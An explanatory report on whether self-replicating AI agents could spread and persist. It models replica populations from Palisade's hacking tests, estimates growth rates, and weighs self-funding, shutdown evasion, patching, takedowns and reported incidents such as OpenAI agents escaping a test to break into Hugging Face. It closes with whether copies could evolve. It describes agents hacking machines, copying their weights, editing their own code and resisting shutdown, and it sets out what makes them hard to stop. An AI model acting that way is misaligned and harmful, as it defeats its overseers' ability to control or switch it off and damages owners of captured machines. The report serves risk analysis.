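A short calculation comes very close to that figure. Suppose that every copy attacks a new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in the test. The population then multiplies by 1.81 in each round, and twelve hours allow 16 rounds:

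1.81^16 ≈ 13,300

The table changes one assumption at a time. It counts the original agent as part of the population.

| Assumption | Population after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Unlimited suitable targets, 81% success | 13,300 |
| Success rate of 33%, as for Qwen3.6-27B | 96 |
| Opus keeps attacking, but its replicas succeed 19% of the time | 66 |
| One machine in 100 is suitable, and ruling out each of the others takes a minute | 19 |
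| One machine in 100 is suitable, and each of the others takes 45 minutes | 1 |

The unlimited supply of known targets matters most. Without it, even a 100% success rate would raise the figure from 19 to only 32. The success rate also matters a lot, because the calculation applies it 16 times.

The third row corrects an inconsistency that may also affect the simulator. Opus's replicas would run Qwen3.5-122B, so they would have only that model's abilities. The 13,000 replicas would also need 26,000 H100 processors, two for each replica, which would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour at the rental prices Palisade gives.

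According to The Decoder, Palisade's researchers call the projection an upper limit because the agents knew which weakly defended machines to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find suitable machines, and strong defences would stop most attempts immediately. The researchers don't expect these barriers to last, because AI agents are improving quickly, particularly at hacking.

### Earning money and resisting shutdown

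Stealing machines is only one way for a population to grow. METR's 2024 threat model of rogue replication concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes such agents as a distinct class of threat. Both abilities affect R, because acquiring resources lets a copy make or pay for more copies, and evading shutdown gives it more time to do so.

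An agent that rents its machines has to earn more than its own server bill to pay for the next copy. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists ways people have tried to make agents fund themselves, including prediction markets, gig work, job applications and launching cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail. The essay says that some succeed, but that it's hard to separate results from hype when one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw. It also mentions scams and donations, and suggests that agents could undercut human workers. That price advantage is smaller for an open-weight agent, which has to pay for its own processors.

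The essay also considers how to shut such agents down. A hosting company can easily switch off an ordinary server, but may have trouble if the agent is hard to find or runs on a decentralised network. Financial companies can block cards fairly easily, but an agent might be able to switch between cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone could shut the tokens down. Security researchers can look for flaws in the agent's software. Many people found flaws in OpenClaw, though its developers were fixing them quickly.

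The essay concludes that shutting down an agent could be anything from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest if the agent used an open model and decentralised hosting. But its example of such hosting is Moltbunker, a project it describes as probably a cryptocurrency scam that will never work.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the stronger claim that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. That would be true if copies appeared faster than anyone could remove them. But shutdowns that miss some copies can still end an outbreak if they shorten the average copy's life enough to bring R below one.

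### Limits on growth

#### Scarce hardware

The earlier estimate by Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, of millions of suitable chips among billions of computers implies roughly one computer in a thousand. If an agent could break into a tenth of those, one machine in 10,000 would be suitable. A copy with a 20% chance of being lost each day lasts about five days on average, or 7,200 minutes. If it took a minute to rule out each unsuitable machine and 45 minutes to attack a suitable one:

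R = 7,200 ÷ (9,999 + 45) × 33% ≈ 0.24

The population would soon die out. But if the agent needed only one second to rule out a machine, R would be about 11. Hardware is therefore a weak barrier for an agent that can search quickly without being noticed, though contacting thousands of machines an hour would make the agent easier to detect. No replication test has measured how fast agents can search or how many suitable machines they would find.

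Palisade points out that capable models are getting smaller and that companies are buying more processors. Both trends would increase the share of suitable machines.

#### Patching

A population also uses up its targets as it spreads. If agents choose machines at random, growth stops once the following share of suitable machines is either captured or protected:

1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people need to be immune to stop a disease. Defenders have to protect two-thirds of suitable machines when R is 3, and about 91% when R is 11.

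Cybercrime offers some precedent for defenders keeping up. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year but remains largely manageable, and that much of the defence consists of finding and fixing weaknesses at least as soon as attackers find them.

Patching is less effective against an agent that adapts, as the Toronto one did, and it won't protect devices whose owners never install the patches. AI can also help attackers find new weaknesses. The Decoder reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, but adds that agents could also help defenders fix them.

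#### Competition with criminals

A replicating agent would also have to compete with people, such as the operators of the Kimwolf botnet. Their malware is smaller and faster than a copy of a language model, and a criminal who has captured a machine has good reason to keep other programs off it.

However, Kimwolf's size also shows how many weak devices there are to capture. Criminals who expected to profit from the agents might even help a population survive by supplying it with machines and money.

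#### Takedowns

Police have shut down large botnets before, with mixed results. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a malicious program. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop it, but it was spreading again within a year.

Emotet is an imperfect comparison because people operated it, and people can rebuild a network from nothing. A population of agents with no human backer could recover only if at least one copy survived. Even so, if a takedown removed 99% of the copies without changing R, the population would recover in fewer than seven doublings, or about 20 days if it doubled every three days. To have a lasting effect, defenders would also have to close the routes the copies used to spread.

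Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Ladish's warning that people are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. O'Reilly's objection that Palisade's targets were too poorly defended also applies to this claim.

### Evidence from outside tests

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an open-weight agent sustaining itself outside a test. In October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Sourbut wrote that month that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that a full escape was still hypothetical.

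The closest real incident involved closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. But *On the Loose*, a September essay, notes that the agents did not copy their weights or try to get replacement computing power. Their models stayed on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped the agents by switching those machines off.

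The essay calls these agents rogue but reserves "sovereign" for agents that pay for their own computing and can move between providers. It argues that sovereign agents will exist sooner or later and suggests that the leading systems may already have the necessary abilities. The incident is good evidence that agents can break into real organisations, which laboratory tests could not establish, but it provides no evidence about whether they can install a copy or keep one running.

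The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, went further and said they had created an AI that could fund itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news report, describes a study that discusses Conway, by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hayum notes that agents' abilities were still limited then, though they have improved considerably since. The developers' claim alone is weak evidence that any Conway agent survived without support.

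In November, some people suspected AI agents of causing a series of outages at American companies and the Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK reports that investigators and the companies found ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

A small population could still exist unnoticed. The lack of reports is better evidence against a large, fast-growing one, which would probably have attacked many machines and attracted attention. The lack of reports may reflect a lack of attempts as well as a lack of ability. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried to start a population, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models' measured ability rose.

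### Whether the copies could evolve

A lasting population might become harder to remove over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies better at avoiding detection or earning money would replace the others through natural selection. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that evolution needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a model's weights have none. Agents that only copy their weights, as Fudan's did, therefore cannot evolve.

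The objection applies only to the weights, which are just part of what an agent copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent can change the text files that define it and pass the changes on. Some of the Toronto agents also edited their own code. Selection could act on such changes, though the fixed weights would still limit what the agents could do. An individual agent can also adapt to an obstacle by reasoning about it, without any evolution.

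Hintze tested whether language models could reproduce in a way that allows evolution. In one experiment, a model with about 1.2 million parameters wrote a short program, which trained a new model to write the same program. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies. The errors in the other 17 were all fatal. When Hintze added text that the computer ignored, an error in that text passed to the next generation, which showed that models could inherit changes.

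These tiny models could do little except reproduce, and Hintze's software supplied their computers and ran every step. The experiment therefore does not estimate R outside a laboratory. Hintze also asked larger models to write a tiny replicator of this kind. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. The successful models wrote replicators but did not copy themselves.

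This kind of reproduction would take a capable model far more computation than copying a file. Hintze tested it with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and found that teaching a new model would take billions of tokens and days of processor time, and would pass on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present. A model could instead copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy on data that later generations inherit and change. This would take less computation, but Hintze did not test it.
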